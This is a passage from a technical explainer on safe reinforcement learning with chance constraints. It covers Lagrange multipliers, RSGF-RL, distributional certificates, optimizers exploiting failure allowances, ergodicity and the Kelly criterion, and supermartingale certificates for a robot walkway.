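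$$\delta\cdot\frac1n\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}\gamma^{-k}.$$

With $\gamma = 1$, this upper limit is $\delta$. With 500 steps and $\gamma = 0.99$, the factor multiplying $\delta$ is about 30, so $\delta = 0.1$ gives an upper limit of 3, which is useless because a probability cannot exceed 1. Dividing the allowance by the same factor restores the guarantee but makes the constraint even stricter.

Some requirements limit the total cost $C$ of a run to $d$ instead of forbidding unsafe steps. If costs are never negative, Markov's inequality gives $P(C>d)\le \mathbb{E}[C]/d$, so keeping the expected cost below $\delta d$ keeps the probability of exceeding the limit below $\delta$.

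Lu and Yi measured how much limiting the probability of failure reduces return in a simulated power grid, where a battery earns money by charging and discharging but can help to overload the lines. They allowed the total overload to exceed its limit in 15% of runs. The best policy that met this requirement returned 4.464. The best return under the corresponding limit on the average was 4.455, even though that limit was tested with random mixtures of policies allowed. The returns differ by only about 0.2%, so the stricter constraint did little harm in this case.

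### The whole run as a training signal

Policy-gradient training can work with the failure probability itself. The method described earlier weights the actions of each run by the run's return. To find out how the parameters $\theta$ affect the probability of a safe run, the engineer replaces the return with 1 for a safe run and 0 for a failed one:

$$\nabla_\theta P_\theta(\text{safe})=\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\mathbb{1}_{\text{safe}}-b\big)\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big].$$

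The engineer can set the baseline $b$ to any number. The choice doesn't change the average of the estimates, but a good one makes them less noisy. Mestres and colleagues show that a formula of this kind holds for any bounded function of the whole run.

Suppose the delivery robot takes the ramp with probability $q = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$ and the tunnel otherwise. The success probability is $1-0.1q$, and its derivative with respect to $\theta$ is $-0.1q(1-q)$, which equals $-0.025$ at $q = 0.5$.

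The formula gives the same result. The derivative of the log-probability is 0.5 for the ramp and −0.5 for the tunnel. With $b = 0$, successful ramp runs contribute 0.45 × 0.5, failed ramp runs contribute 0, and tunnel runs contribute 0.5 × (−0.5). The sum is −0.025, so training shifts the robot towards the tunnel.

A single run estimates this gradient poorly, since it gives 0.5, −0.5 or 0, with a standard deviation of about 0.49. The robot must average about 380 runs before the typical error is as small as the gradient itself. With $b = 0.95$, the success probability at this point, 18 runs are enough.

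Rare failures make this harder. If a policy fails once in 1,000 runs, a batch of 100 runs has a 90% chance of containing no failures, in which case nothing in the batch distinguishes safe actions from dangerous ones. When a failure does occur, the formula gives the same weight to every action in the run, including harmless ones. Mestres and colleagues found that training on this 0/1 signal tended to stall, possibly because the signal is sparse. In their robot experiments, they used the cost of each unsafe step instead.

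### Lagrange multipliers

The usual way to combine return and constraint is to add them up with a weight $\lambda$, called a Lagrange multiplier. If the required success probability is $p_{\min}$, training maximizes

$$J(\pi)+\lambda\,\big(p(\pi)-p_{\min}\big)$$

and adjusts $\lambda$ along the way. The multiplier goes up while the policy succeeds too rarely and down while it succeeds more often than necessary. For a fixed $\lambda$, this amounts to a bonus of $\lambda$ for every success, or equally a penalty of $\lambda$ for every failure. The advantage over the penalties discussed earlier is that the engineer doesn't have to guess the right size.

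In the running example, maximizing the weighted sum can lead to the wrong choice. The success probabilities and expected returns were 0.95 and 9.5 for A, 0.02 and 20 for B, and 0.80 and 12 for C. Suppose the engineer requires a success probability of at least 0.75. A and C meet this requirement, and C has the higher expected return. But B maximizes the weighted sum when $\lambda$ is below about 10.26, C when it is between 10.26 and 16.7, and A when it is above 16.7.

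If $\lambda$ starts at 0, the agent learns B. B succeeds too rarely, so $\lambda$ rises until the agent switches to C. C succeeds more often than necessary, so $\lambda$ falls again and the agent returns to B. The policies may meet the requirement on average over training, but training could stop while the agent is using B, which fails in 98% of runs.

The best solution is a random mixture of B and C. At the critical value of $\lambda$, every mixture has the same weighted sum, so the multiplier alone can't determine the proportions. In *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control*, Schmid, Miller and colleagues (2026) handle this by computing one policy with $\lambda$ just below the critical value and another just above it, then mixing them. Otsubo (2024), in *Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability*, also uses a random choice among deterministic policies to minimize cost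 with a cap on the failure probability.

A neural network usually changes more gradually than the policy does in this three-policy example. Still, Mestres and colleagues note that multiplier methods generally don't guarantee that the policy meets the constraint during training, which matters if the agent learns on a real robot.

### Robust safe gradient flow

Mestres and colleagues propose an update that looks at the constraint before each step. Let $V_0$ be minus the expected return, and let $V_1$ be the failure probability minus its limit $\delta$, so that the policy meets the constraint when $V_1\le 0$. The method, called RSGF-RL, chooses the direction $\xi$ in which to change the parameters by solving

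$$\min_\xi\ \tfrac12\|\xi+\nabla V_0\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \alpha V_1+\nabla V_1^{\top}\xi+\tfrac{\beta}{2}\|\xi\|^2\le 0 .$$

The update stays as close as the constraint permits to $-\nabla V_0$, the direction that increases the expected return fastest. The term $\nabla V_1^{\top}\xi$ is the predicted increase in the failure probability from the step, and the term with $\beta$ adds a margin for small errors in this prediction. The constant $\alpha$ controls how quickly the policy may close the remaining distance to the limit.

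Suppose a policy has one parameter, $\alpha=\beta=1$, and raising the parameter increases the failure probability at a rate of 1. The algorithm changes the parameter by $h\xi$, where $h$ is the step size, and $\xi$ would be 1 if only the return mattered. If the failure probability is 0.1 below the limit, the constraint reduces $\xi$ to about 0.095. At the limit, $\xi$ is 0. If the failure probability is 0.1 above the limit, $\xi$ is about −0.106, and the policy moves back towards safety although this lowers the return.

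With exact values and small enough steps, a policy that starts out safe stays safe throughout training. In practice, the algorithm has to estimate $V_1$ and both gradients from $N$ runs per update. Write $v_t$ for the value of $V_1$ after $t$ updates with a constant step size $h$. Mestres and colleagues prove that

$$v_t\le \bar c+(1-\alpha h)^t\,(v_0-\bar c),$$

where

$$\bar c=\zeta+\varepsilon+\frac{(\sqrt m\,\tilde\zeta+\varepsilon)^2}{2\alpha(\beta-Lh)}.$$

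Here $\varepsilon$ is the allowed sampling error, $\zeta$ is the systematic error in the estimate of $V_1$, and $\tilde\zeta$ is the systematic error in each component of its gradient. The policy has $m$ parameters, and $L$ limits how fast the gradient of $V_1$ can change. A policy that starts out safe exceeds the limit by at most $\bar c$. If a policy starts out unsafe, its excess shrinks towards $\bar c$. An engineer who needs the original limit to hold can tighten it by $\bar c$ in advance.

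The bound holds for all of the first $K$ updates with probability at least $1-K\bar\delta$ if $N$ is large enough. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, 1,000 updates and an overall confidence of 95%, estimating the failure probability alone takes about 226,000 runs per update. The number of runs needed to estimate the gradient also grows in proportion to the number of parameters.

One of the two robots in the experiments, a Unitree G1 humanoid, learned to walk, squat and crawl in simulation. Each task had its own safety limits. When walking, for example, the robot had to keep its base at least 0.67 metres above the ground and its tilt within set angles. In all three tasks, RSGF-RL broke the safety limits less often than the standard PPO algorithm with the same reward function. In the walking task, its final reward was comparable to PPO's.

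For squatting, Mestres and colleagues also compared RSGF-RL with established methods for constrained training. RSGF-RL was safer than PPO with a Lagrange multiplier and performed about as well. PPO with a fixed safety penalty did as well as RSGF-RL when the penalty had the right weight, but that weight depended heavily on the task, and the researchers saw no clear way to choose it in advance.

The second robot was a small Crazyflie drone that had to fly to changing targets while some obstacles moved towards it. RSGF-RL kept the violation rate low throughout training, with returns comparable to PPO's. PPO became unstable when the researchers increased its safety penalties. The policies then ran on both physical robots without further training, and the drone avoided its obstacles. The paper doesn't report how many flights were made, so the hardware test doesn't establish a success probability.

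Mestres and colleagues acknowledge that these experiments don't meet all the conditions of their theorem. They used fewer runs per update than the theorem requires and broke its condition on the step size. They estimated the gradients with standard PPO techniques, whose systematic errors nobody has bounded tightly. In the crawling task, the constraint also became stricter during training, which the theorem doesn't fully cover.

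The chosen constants are also a problem. For the humanoid, $\alpha$ was 0.00002 and $\beta$ was 1. Even with no systematic error and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, $\bar c$ is above 2.5, which doesn't limit the failure probability because a probability can't exceed 1. For the drone, $\alpha$ was 0.1, and $\bar c$ could be close to 0.01 if all the other conditions held. The low violation rates are therefore experimental evidence that the method works, but the theorem doesn't explain them.

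### Bellman distributional certificates

Lu and Yi estimate the transition probabilities once and use them to check all policies. Testing each candidate policy separately would waste data, because runs that show one policy to be safe don't generally show anything about another. A model with 20 states and 5 actions has about 95 trillion deterministic policies, even if the action depends only on the state.

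Their constraint limits the probability that a run's total discounted cost exceeds a budget. As in the earlier method for reaching a return threshold, they add the remaining budget to the state. A table then gives the probability of going over budget for each combination of state, remaining budget and time. They call this table a Bellman distributional certificate when it is computed so that no entry is below the true probability.

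Suppose a robot has to cross three patches of ice, slips on each with probability 0.1, and may slip at most once. Let $q_k(b)$ be the probability of too many slips when $k$ patches remain and $b$ more slips are allowed. Then

$$q_k(b)=0.1\,q_{k-1}(b-1)+0.9\,q_{k-1}(b),$$

with a value of 1 once the budget is negative and 0 if the robot finishes within budget. Starting from the end gives $q_3(1) = 0.028$.

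The learner must estimate the slip probability of 0.1 from samples, so Lu and Yi replace the true probability with the worst one still compatible with the data. The table below assumes that the robot slipped in exactly 10% of the samples, the model has 100 state-action pairs, and the confidence level is 95%.

| Data per combination | Slip probability used | $q_2(0)$ | $q_2(1)$ | $q_3(1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
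| True value known | 0.100 | 0.190 | 0.010 | 0.028 |
| 10,000 samples | 0.118 | 0.223 | 0.014 | 0.039 |
| 100 samples | 0.306 | 0.518 | 0.094 | 0.224 |

An engineer who allows a failure probability of 5% can certify the crossing with 10,000 samples but not with 100, although the crossing is equally safe in both cases.

The confidence level applies to all 100 transition estimates at once. If the true probabilities lie within their ranges, the certificate is valid for every policy, including one the learner chose after looking at the data. The confidence level therefore doesn't need to be corrected for the 95 trillion candidate policies.

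Costs in the general method can be fractions, so Lu and Yi round each cost up and the budget down. Costs can also continue forever, so they stop the calculation once the remaining discounted costs are negligible and reserve part of the budget for them. These choices favor safety, so a policy whose total cost often ends just under the limit may fail the rounded test even if the learner knows every probability exactly.

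Up to constants and logarithms, the number of samples they need for each combination of state and action is

$$\frac{H^3}{\varepsilon^2}+\frac{H}{\rho^2},\qquad\text{with } H=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}.$$

The first term is what is usually needed to find a policy whose return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best. The second is what the chance constraint adds. Here $\rho$ is a safety margin, meaning that the learner's policy is compared with the best policy whose failure probability is at least $\rho$ below the limit. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\rho = 0.01$, the second term is a million. Lu and Yi also prove that no learner can do substantially better in the worst case.

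In the power-grid test, 5,000 samples per combination were enough to find the best policy in all 60 trials. A comparable method that limits the average cost found no policy with up to 10,000 samples. Even with a million, its policies had a slightly lower return than the best one.

The theory makes strong assumptions. The learner must be able to sample any action in any state, which normally requires a simulator, and must know a limit on how many different states can follow an action. Lu and Yi also assume a solver that finds a nearly optimal policy among the certified ones, but they don't claim that it can be fast. The guarantee covers only deterministic policies, not random mixtures of them.

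They also describe a version that learns from whole runs without estimating transition probabilities. It tests its final policy on fresh runs and returns "unresolved" if the test doesn't show that the policy is safe enough. A policy that passes meets the constraint at the stated confidence level, but it may be far from the best one.

### How an optimizer spends its failure allowance

As the earlier mixture of A and C showed, an optimizer chooses a policy that fails as often as the requirement allows if that raises the return. A 75% success requirement allows failure 25% of the time, and C fails only 20% of the time. If the agent uses B with probability $w$ and C otherwise, its success probability is $0.8-0.78w$ and its expected return is $12+8w$. The largest $w$ that meets the requirement is about 0.064, which raises the expected return from 12 to about 12.5.

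Over 10,000 runs, the mixture fails about 500 more times than C alone, and its total return is about 5,100 higher. The gain is therefore about 10.3 per additional failure, which is the critical value of the multiplier. An engineer who specified "at least 75%" gets exactly 75%, even if they hoped for more.

Optimization can also concentrate failures at particular addresses. If the limit on the probability of failure applies only to the average over many addresses, the best policy may never deliver to the most expensive one.

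Failing on purpose is even more attractive when failure carries little penalty. Schmid and colleagues give an example with a single decision between two actions. One action has no penalty and always fails. The other has a penalty of 1 and succeeds half the time. The required success probability is 25%.

An agent that always takes the second action succeeds in 50% of runs at an average cost of 1. An agent that tosses a fair coin to choose between the two actions succeeds in 25% of runs at an average cost of 0.5, and this is the only optimal policy. The coin toss halves the success rate, but a successful run has a cost of 1 under either policy.

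The same thing happened in simulations of a delivery robot in four cluttered environments. The robot had to reach a target within 15 steps without hitting an obstacle in at least 60% of runs, while driving as little as possible. In some runs, the standard controller kept the robot near the start from the outset. In the rest, the robot took a long, safe route. Lowering the required success probability didn't reduce the driving in successful runs, but only made the robot stay near the start more often.

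Whether this is a defect depends on the constraint. Schmid and colleagues mention a building that is allowed to reach 26 °C instead of 23 °C on some summer days. Letting the temperature rise when cooling is expensive is a sensible use of the allowance. But an airline doesn't benefit from saving fuel because a plane crashed.

### Counting cost only on successful runs

One of the two objectives that Otsubo studies addresses this by minimizing the average cost of successful runs, with a cap on the failure probability. Giving up at the start then no longer lowers the average, but a policy can lower it by making expensive runs fail.

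For instance, a delivery through the hallway in the earlier example takes 2.67 moves on average. If the robot gives up after two failed attempts, its successful deliveries average only 2.29 moves, because this average excludes the slow ones. The robot now fails in 16% of runs instead of none, but still meets a requirement to succeed in at least 75%.

Schmid and colleagues avoid this by giving every run a weight between 0 and 1. The probabilities of the successful runs, multiplied by their weights, must add up to at least the required level, and only the runs that are counted add to the controller's total cost. Failed runs get a weight of 0, and so do successful runs whose cost is too high. A slow delivery in the hallway therefore adds nothing to the total, and the robot has no reason to abandon it. The controller tracks the accumulated cost of a run by including it in the state.

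The controller may also have no reason to complete the slow delivery, so policies with different success probabilities can tie. In the two-action example, the coin toss and the policy that always tries score equally under the new objective. Schmid and colleagues propose a second optimization to select the safest policy. It doesn't break this tie because it maximizes the weighted success probability, which is 25% for both policies. They found no noticeable ties in their simulations with more steps.

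The table shows average costs over 1,000 simulated runs for each controller, both computed by dynamic programming.

| Environment | Failed runs, standard | Failed runs, new | Successful runs, standard | Successful runs, new | All runs, standard | All runs, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 0.96 | 6.85 | 16.38 | 16.23 | 9.84 | 12.53 |
| Simple with slit | 0.68 | 6.75 | 16.23 | 14.31 | 9.46 | 11.39 |
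| Zigzag | 0.72 | 6.83 | 13.30 | 12.63 | 8.47 | 10.16 |
| Balls | 0.73 | 4.10 | 9.21 | 7.04 | 5.85 | 5.93 |

Under the standard controller, failed runs had a cost below 1 because the robot hardly moved. The new controller made real attempts, and its successful runs had a 1% to 24% lower cost. The average cost over all runs rose in every environment, by more than a quarter in the simple one. An operator who also pays for the energy used in failed runs would therefore lose money by switching to the new controller.

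The new controller doesn't fail less often, either. The averages in the table imply that both controllers succeeded in roughly 56% to 62% of runs. The standard controller failed by leaving the robot standing near its starting point, while the new one failed during risky manoeuvres close to obstacles. If a collision would wreck the robot and the parcel can wait, standing still is the less harmful failure. The requirement did not distinguish between these failures, so an engineer who cares about the difference needs a separate, stricter limit on collisions.

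Tracking the accumulated cost also makes the calculation larger. The table of states grew from 50 × 50 to 50 × 50 × 225 entries, so Schmid and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, which doesn't need such a table. Its successful runs had a lower cost than the standard controller's only in the simple environment. In the environment with the slit, the learned policy never found the shortcut. They suspect the cause is their training procedure, which starts from a policy that is as safe as possible and only then gives up some safety to lower the cost.

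The remedy of leaving failures out of the objective wouldn't change anything in the running example, because failures there already return 0. The mixture of B and C still earns 12.5. The incentive to include B comes from its rare return of 1,000. To remove that incentive, the engineer can require a success probability of 80% instead of 75%, or keep the requirement and add a penalty for each failure. With a penalty between 10.3 and 16.7, C alone becomes the best choice. If the penalty is too small, the agent again fails as often as the requirement allows, but the requirement still keeps the success probability at 75%.

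## When one agent takes the same risk again and again

Policy B earned more in total than policy A over 10,000 independent runs because the returns of separate runs add up. That reasoning can fail for a single agent that takes the same risk repeatedly, since each outcome may change how much the agent has to risk next or whether it can continue.

### A coin game with a rising average

The physicist Ole Peters starts his talk on this problem, *Ergodicity Economics*, with a game in which a player tosses a fair coin. Heads increases the player's wealth by 50%, and tails reduces it by 40%.

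The average gain is 5% a round, so a player who starts with 100 points has an expected wealth of $100 \times 1.05^T$ after $T$ rounds. But one heads and one tails together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. In a long game about half the tosses are heads, so a typical player loses 10% every two rounds, or about 5% a round.

After two rounds, the four equally likely results are 225, 90, 90 and 36 points. They average 110.25, but a player has only a one in four chance of being ahead.

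After 1,000 rounds, a player is ahead only if at least 558 flips land heads, which has a probability of about 1.4 in 10,000. The median wealth is about $10^{-21}$ points, while the expected wealth is about $10^{23}$. Almost all of that expectation comes from runs with around 714 heads. The chance of that many heads is less than one in $10^{40}$, so in practice no simulation will include such a run.

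Policy B had a fixed success probability of 2%, whereas in the coin game the chance of being ahead falls the longer the player continues, even as the expected return rises. Most people would turn down a repeated gamble of this kind, according to *This 'fix' for economic theory changes everything from gambles to Ponzi schemes* (2019), a news report on Peters's work.

### Ergodic rewards

*Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2023) describes the problem in terms of ergodicity. Rewards are ergodic if, with probability 1, the average reward per step over one very long run equals the expected reward at a single step. One long run then gives the same average as many parallel runs. In the coin game, the expected reward grows by 5% every round, but in almost every run the rewards shrink towards 0.

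This differs from the usual meaning of an ergodic MDP, in which the starting state eventually stops mattering. Baumann and colleagues give the example of an agent that stays in its first state forever and earns 1 at every step, so the starting state always matters but both averages are 1.

The rewards in their example of non-ergodicity are ergodic by their own definition. An agent moves at random between a state that gives a reward of 1 and a state that gives −1. They argue that its rewards are not ergodic because the variance of the total grows without limit, but by the law of large numbers the average reward per step still converges to the expected reward, 0.

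In general, the two averages agree in the long run if there are finitely many states, the reward depends only on the state, and the agent can always get from any state to any other. They can differ if rewards scale with what the agent has already accumulated, as in the coin game, or if the agent can enter a state it can't leave.

### The Kelly criterion

Suppose the player can stake any fraction $F$ of their current wealth on each toss. Heads multiplies wealth by $1+0.5F$ and tails by $1-0.4F$. Expected wealth after $T$ rounds is $100(1+0.05F)^T$, so staking everything maximizes it for every $T$.

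In a long run with equally many heads and tails, the logarithm of wealth grows per round by

$$g(F)=\tfrac12\ln(1+0.5F)+\tfrac12\ln(1-0.4F)=\tfrac12\ln(1+0.1F-0.2F^2).$$

The derivative is zero where $0.1-0.4F=0$, so the best stake is $F=0.25$. This is the Kelly criterion, which John Kelly published in 1956.

| Stake | Expected growth per round | Typical growth per round | Median wealth after 1,000 rounds | Chance of being ahead after 1,000 rounds |
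|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% | 0.4% | 5,400 | 99.8% |
| 25% | 1.25% | 0.6% | 50,000 | 96% |
| 50% | 2.5% | 0% | 100 | 49% |
| 100% | 5% | −5.1% | almost 0 | 0.014% |

Any stake above 50% makes typical wealth shrink, although it raises the expected wealth.

### What a standard algorithm learned

Baumann and colleagues used proximal policy optimization (PPO) to train an agent to choose the stake, with the change in wealth each round as its reward. After 100,000 training episodes, they ran the learned policy 100 times for 1,000 rounds each, starting each run with 100 points. The median final wealth was 0.00025 points, and the mean was 115.

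A player who staked everything would have a far lower median, so PPO hadn't learned the policy that maximizes expected wealth. If the stake was constant, it was probably about 70%.

They then trained PPO again with the change in the logarithm of wealth as the reward. These changes sum to the logarithm of final wealth minus a constant, so maximizing their expected sum maximizes $g$. The median rose to 5,645 and the mean to 15,883.

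The second policy therefore had the higher mean as well, although only the first was trained to maximize average wealth. A sample of 100 runs is too small to include the first policy's rare large wins. When Baumann and colleagues ran the first policy a million times, its mean was about 48,000. Even that is far below the true expected wealth, which would be more than $10^{16}$ with a constant stake of 70%.

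The log-trained policy wasn't optimal either. Its median and mean both fit a stake of roughly 10%, while a stake of 25% has a median of about 50,000. Baumann and colleagues say that results vary between training runs, and that the log-trained agent sometimes gets stuck staking nothing. It then keeps its 100 points, which is still much better than the typical result without the logarithm.

Unlike the square-root utility discussed earlier, the logarithm can serve as a step-by-step reward here, because the reward can depend on current wealth.

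### Learning the transformation from data

The logarithm is right for the coin game because gains and losses are proportional to wealth, but it would be wrong for the second part of Litvin's game, where the rewards add up.

If the engineer doesn't know how rewards depend on the return so far, Baumann and colleagues estimate a suitable transformation $h$ from a recorded run. They look for one that makes the changes in $h$ vary by about the same amount whatever the current return is:

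$$h(x)=\int^{x}\frac{du}{\sqrt{v(u)}}$$

Here $v(u)$ is the variance of the next change when the current return is $u$. In practice, the method uses the average squared change instead. It fits a smooth curve to the logarithm of the squared changes as a function of the current return, then uses the curve to calculate $h$. The agent's new reward is the change in $h$.

In the coin game at full stake, a player with wealth $u$ gains $0.5u$ or loses $0.4u$. The average squared change is $0.205u^2$, its square root is about $0.45u$, and the integral of $1/(0.45u)$ is about $2.2\ln u$. The method therefore recovers the logarithm, apart from a constant factor that doesn't affect which policy is best. If the typical size of a change doesn't depend on the return, $h$ is a straight line and the original rewards are already suitable.

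PPO trained with the learned transformation had a median final wealth of about 17,500 and a mean of about 957,000 over 100 runs. The median is higher than with the exact logarithm, but results vary between training runs, so this doesn't show that the learned version is better.

Baumann and colleagues also tried an exponential transformation, which is common in risk-sensitive reinforcement learning. With risk-averse settings, the agent always learned to stake nothing, and with risk-seeking settings, the numbers became too large for the computer. They show that this transformation suits returns that grow logarithmically, not the exponential growth of the coin game.

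### Benchmark results

In most tasks, the right transformation may change with the policy. Baumann and colleagues therefore combined their method with REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient algorithm that collects a whole run before each update, and re-estimated $h$ from each run. They compared it with ordinary REINFORCE on two standard simulated tasks, with five training runs each. They measured robustness by changing the simulated machine between training and testing.

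In cart-pole, the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright. In the test, the pole was twice as long and episodes lasted 200 steps instead of 100. The new method came slightly closer to the maximum return of 200 than ordinary REINFORCE did.

It isn't clear that ergodicity explains this difference. The agent earns 1 for each step the pole stays up, so the changes in return are all the same size and $h$ should be close to a straight line.

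The difference was much larger in reacher, where a robot arm must move its tip to a target point. One of the arm's links was 50% longer in the test. Ordinary REINFORCE ended close to the lowest possible return, while the new method still performed well. Both experiments measured average return on a modified machine, and the reported results don't include how often the agent succeeded.

The method also needs a complete sequence of returns, so it doesn't yet work with algorithms that update after every step. Its transformation depends only on the return so far, not on the state, but in Litvin's full game the player would need the logarithm during the roulette part and untransformed rewards afterwards.

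### Estimating growth directly

Sheng and Baumann (2025), in *Beyond expected value*, don't estimate a transformation. They maximize a weighted sum of the expected return and the long-run growth rate $G$:

$$(1-\lambda)\,J+\lambda\,G$$

The estimate of $G$ is the $N$th root of the total reward over a window of $N$ steps, with the sign of the total kept. With $N = 2$, a total of 100 counts as 10 and a total of 10,000 counts as 100, so large rewards have less influence.

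It may be better to think of the method as a way of compressing large rewards, because its estimate isn't really a growth rate. A player who stakes 25% in the coin game has the same growth rate with 100 points as with 10,000, but with 10,000 points the rewards are a hundred times larger and the estimate for $N = 2$ is ten times larger.

Sheng and Baumann tested their method on cart-pole and on Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing, and measured returns over 100 episodes. The median return was higher than with ordinary multi-step Q-learning for every nonzero $\lambda$ they tried in Lunar Lander, and for most values in cart-pole. They report that the mean also improved. But in Lunar Lander, their method used non-overlapping windows of steps, while they describe the baseline's windows as overlapping, and this difference may account for part of the improvement there.

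### Repeating the bet during training

In *Model-Agnostic Solutions for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Non-Ergodic Contexts*, Verbruggen, Vanhoyweghen and Ginis (2026) keep the reward unchanged and repeat the same bet several times within each training episode.

In the first test, a safe action multiplies wealth by 1.2. A risky action halves wealth with probability $p$ and doubles it otherwise. The risky action has the higher expected wealth if $p$ is below 0.53, but the higher long-run growth only if $p$ is below 0.37. Agents trained on single bets switched to the safe action when $p$ was near 0.53. When the bet was repeated, the switching point moved towards 0.37.

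In their second test, an agent chooses what fraction of its wealth to invest in an asset that either triples or falls to a fifth of its value. If both outcomes are equally likely, the Kelly stake is 37.5%. Agents trained on single rounds learned to invest nearly everything or nearly nothing, depending on the probability of winning. Agents trained on episodes of up to 20 rounds learned to invest close to the Kelly stake.

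Repetition doesn't change which stake has the highest expected return. With equal odds, investing everything in each of 20 rounds gives the highest expected wealth, about 12,000 times the original amount, but leaves the median player with 0.6% of their original wealth.

Verbruggen and colleagues argue that in long episodes the agent learns from typical outcomes, because these make up most of its experience. Baumann and colleagues instead attribute PPO's failure in the coin game to a few very large wins among the 100,000 training episodes, which made the risky stake look valuable. Whether repetition leads to caution therefore seems to depend on the training algorithm and on luck. An algorithm that estimated expected wealth perfectly would still stake everything.

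### A delivery robot that can be destroyed

When rewards simply add up, repeated risk can also make a policy look better than it is. Suppose a delivery robot can take a fast route or a safe one on each trip. The fast route has a 1% chance of destroying the robot and earns 89 points a trip on average, including the trips that destroy it. The safe route always earns 80.

An engineer who compares single trips will choose the fast route. But a destroyed robot makes no more deliveries, so the expected total over $n$ trips on the fast route is

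$$89\,(1+0.99+\dots+0.99^{\,n-1})=8{,}900\,(1-0.99^n),$$

compared with $80n$ on the safe route. The fast route has the higher total for up to 22 trips and the safe route for 23 or more. Over 100 trips, the totals are about 5,640 and 8,000, and the robot has only a 37% chance of surviving on the fast route.

Expected return therefore favours the safe route if the engineer counts the robot's whole working life, so the mistake was to consider only one trip. A low discount factor has a similar effect. With $\gamma$ below about 0.918, the fast route ranks first even if the robot could work forever.

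A longer horizon doesn't help in the coin game. Staking everything gives the highest expected wealth whether the game lasts one round or a thousand, so the problem comes from maximizing the average. On the fast route, however, the expected reward on a late trip falls towards 0, as the reward does in a single long run.

Maximizing expected return over the full horizon still doesn't make the robot reliable. If it will retire after a known number of trips, the policy with the highest expected return takes the safe route until 11 trips remain, then switches to the fast route. By then the robot's future earnings are too small to justify giving up 9 points a trip for safety. The robot therefore has a 10.5% chance of being destroyed during its last 11 trips.

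If the robot must survive, the engineer has to require that separately. For a 95% chance of surviving 100 trips, the risk on each trip must be no more than about one in 1,950.

### Growth is not success by a deadline

In the coin game, a player who uses the Kelly stake will, with probability 1, eventually overtake and stay ahead of a player who always stakes any other fixed fraction. But that may take too long. After 100 rounds, 31% of Kelly players have less than they started with, and 14% have lost more than half. Among players who stake 10% each round, only 18% have less than they started with.

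Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020) give a more extreme example in *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem*. A person starts with \$10,000 and chooses between two processes that each last three rounds. The first divides wealth by 1,000 in every round. The second multiplies wealth by 10 in each round with probability 0.9999, and otherwise divides it by $10^{200{,}000}$.

The first process has the higher growth rate. It loses 3 powers of ten per round, while the second loses 19 on average because of its rare disaster. But after three rounds, the first leaves a small fraction of a cent, and the second leaves \$10 million with a probability of 99.97%. It takes about 7,000 rounds for the disaster to become more likely than not.

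Growth is also only one possible aim. Toda (2023), in *‘Ergodicity Economics’ is Pseudoscience*, criticizes Peters's broader claims about economics and points out that maximizing long-run growth gives the same answer as maximizing the expected logarithm of wealth, which is a special case of expected utility. Economists have objected since the 1970s that many investors have other preferences.

Toda compares the two approaches for an investor who divides money between a safe and a risky asset. Suppose the safe asset returns 2% a year and the risky one 7%, with a volatility of 20%. The growth-maximizing investor puts 125% of their wealth into the risky asset, borrowing the extra 25%. An investor whose risk aversion is five times as high puts in only 25%.

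The best policy for succeeding by a deadline can be very different from the Kelly stake. Suppose a player with 100 points must be ahead after eight rounds of the coin game. A player who always stakes the Kelly fraction of 25% succeeds 64% of the time. Another player stakes 1, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 points in turn, stopping after the first heads. A win in any round more than covers the earlier losses, so this player fails only if all eight tosses are tails, and succeeds 99.6% of the time. However, the gain is only half a point in half of all runs, and the player loses 51 points in the one run in 256 that fails.

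## Proving a success rate with certificates, shields and fallback policies

Most of the training methods described so far aim for a high success probability but don't prove how reliable the resulting policy is. If the model is small and finite, an engineer can calculate the success probability exactly. For larger systems, and for robots with continuous positions and speeds, the engineer can instead prove a lower bound on it by finding a function that certifies a finished policy, restricting the actions the agent may take, or combining the learned policy with a controller that already works.

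### A certificate for a random walk

Suppose a robot moves along a raised walkway with positions 0 to 10. It starts at 5, its target is 10, and it falls off if it reaches 0. Each move takes it one step towards the target with probability 0.6 and one step back with probability 0.4.

Let $V(x) = (2/3)^x$. This function is 1 where the robot falls off and shrinks towards the target. At position 5 it is about 0.132. After the next move it is 0.088 with probability 0.6 and 0.198 with probability 0.4, which averages 0.132 again. The same holds at every position between the two ends:

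$$0.6\left(\tfrac23\right)^{x+1}+0.4\left(\tfrac23\right)^{x-1}=\left(\tfrac23\right)^{x}(0.4+0.6)=\left(\tfrac23\right)^{x}.$$

A supermartingale is a quantity that never rises on average from one step to the next, whatever has happened so far. $V$ is a supermartingale because it stays the same on average.

The mean of $V$ over all runs is therefore at most 0.132 after any number of moves, if we count a finished run at its final value. Every run in which the robot has fallen off contributes 1 to this mean, and no run contributes less than 0. The robot therefore falls off in at most 13.2% of runs. The general form of this argument is the maximal inequality, which holds for any supermartingale that is never negative and any positive number $c$:

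$$P(V\text{ ever reaches }c)\;\le\;\frac{V(s_0)}{c}.$$

The exact probability of falling off is 11.6%. The bound is a little higher because it counts each successful run as 0 in the mean, when its actual value is $(2/3)^{10}$, or about 0.017.

A function used in this way is called a certificate. The engineer only has to check that an inequality holds for a single move from every state, without simulating runs or summing over trajectories.

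### Proving that the robot arrives

A low probability of falling off doesn't prove that the robot reaches the target. If the robot stood still at position 5, $V$ would never change, so the same certificate would be valid even though the robot never arrived.

The engineer can exclude this by requiring $V$ to fall by at least a fixed amount $\varepsilon > 0$ on average with every move until the run ends. Since $V$ can't fall below 0, the expected number of moves is then at most $V(s_0)/\varepsilon$, so the run ends with probability 1.

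On the walkway, it is enough to add a small term:

$$V(x)=\left(\tfrac23\right)^x+0.001\,(10-x).$$

The robot advances 0.2 steps per move on average, so the new term falls by 0.0002 per move. The function is 0.137 at the start and 1.01 where the robot falls off. The failure probability is therefore at most 13.5%, and the robot reaches its target with probability at least 86.5%. The true probability of success is 88.4%.

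The certificate's bound on time is much looser. It only shows that the average run takes at most about 680 moves, while the true average is about 19. A separate function for time, $5(10-x)$, gives a better bound. It starts at 25 and falls by 1 per move on average, so the expected number of moves is at most 25.

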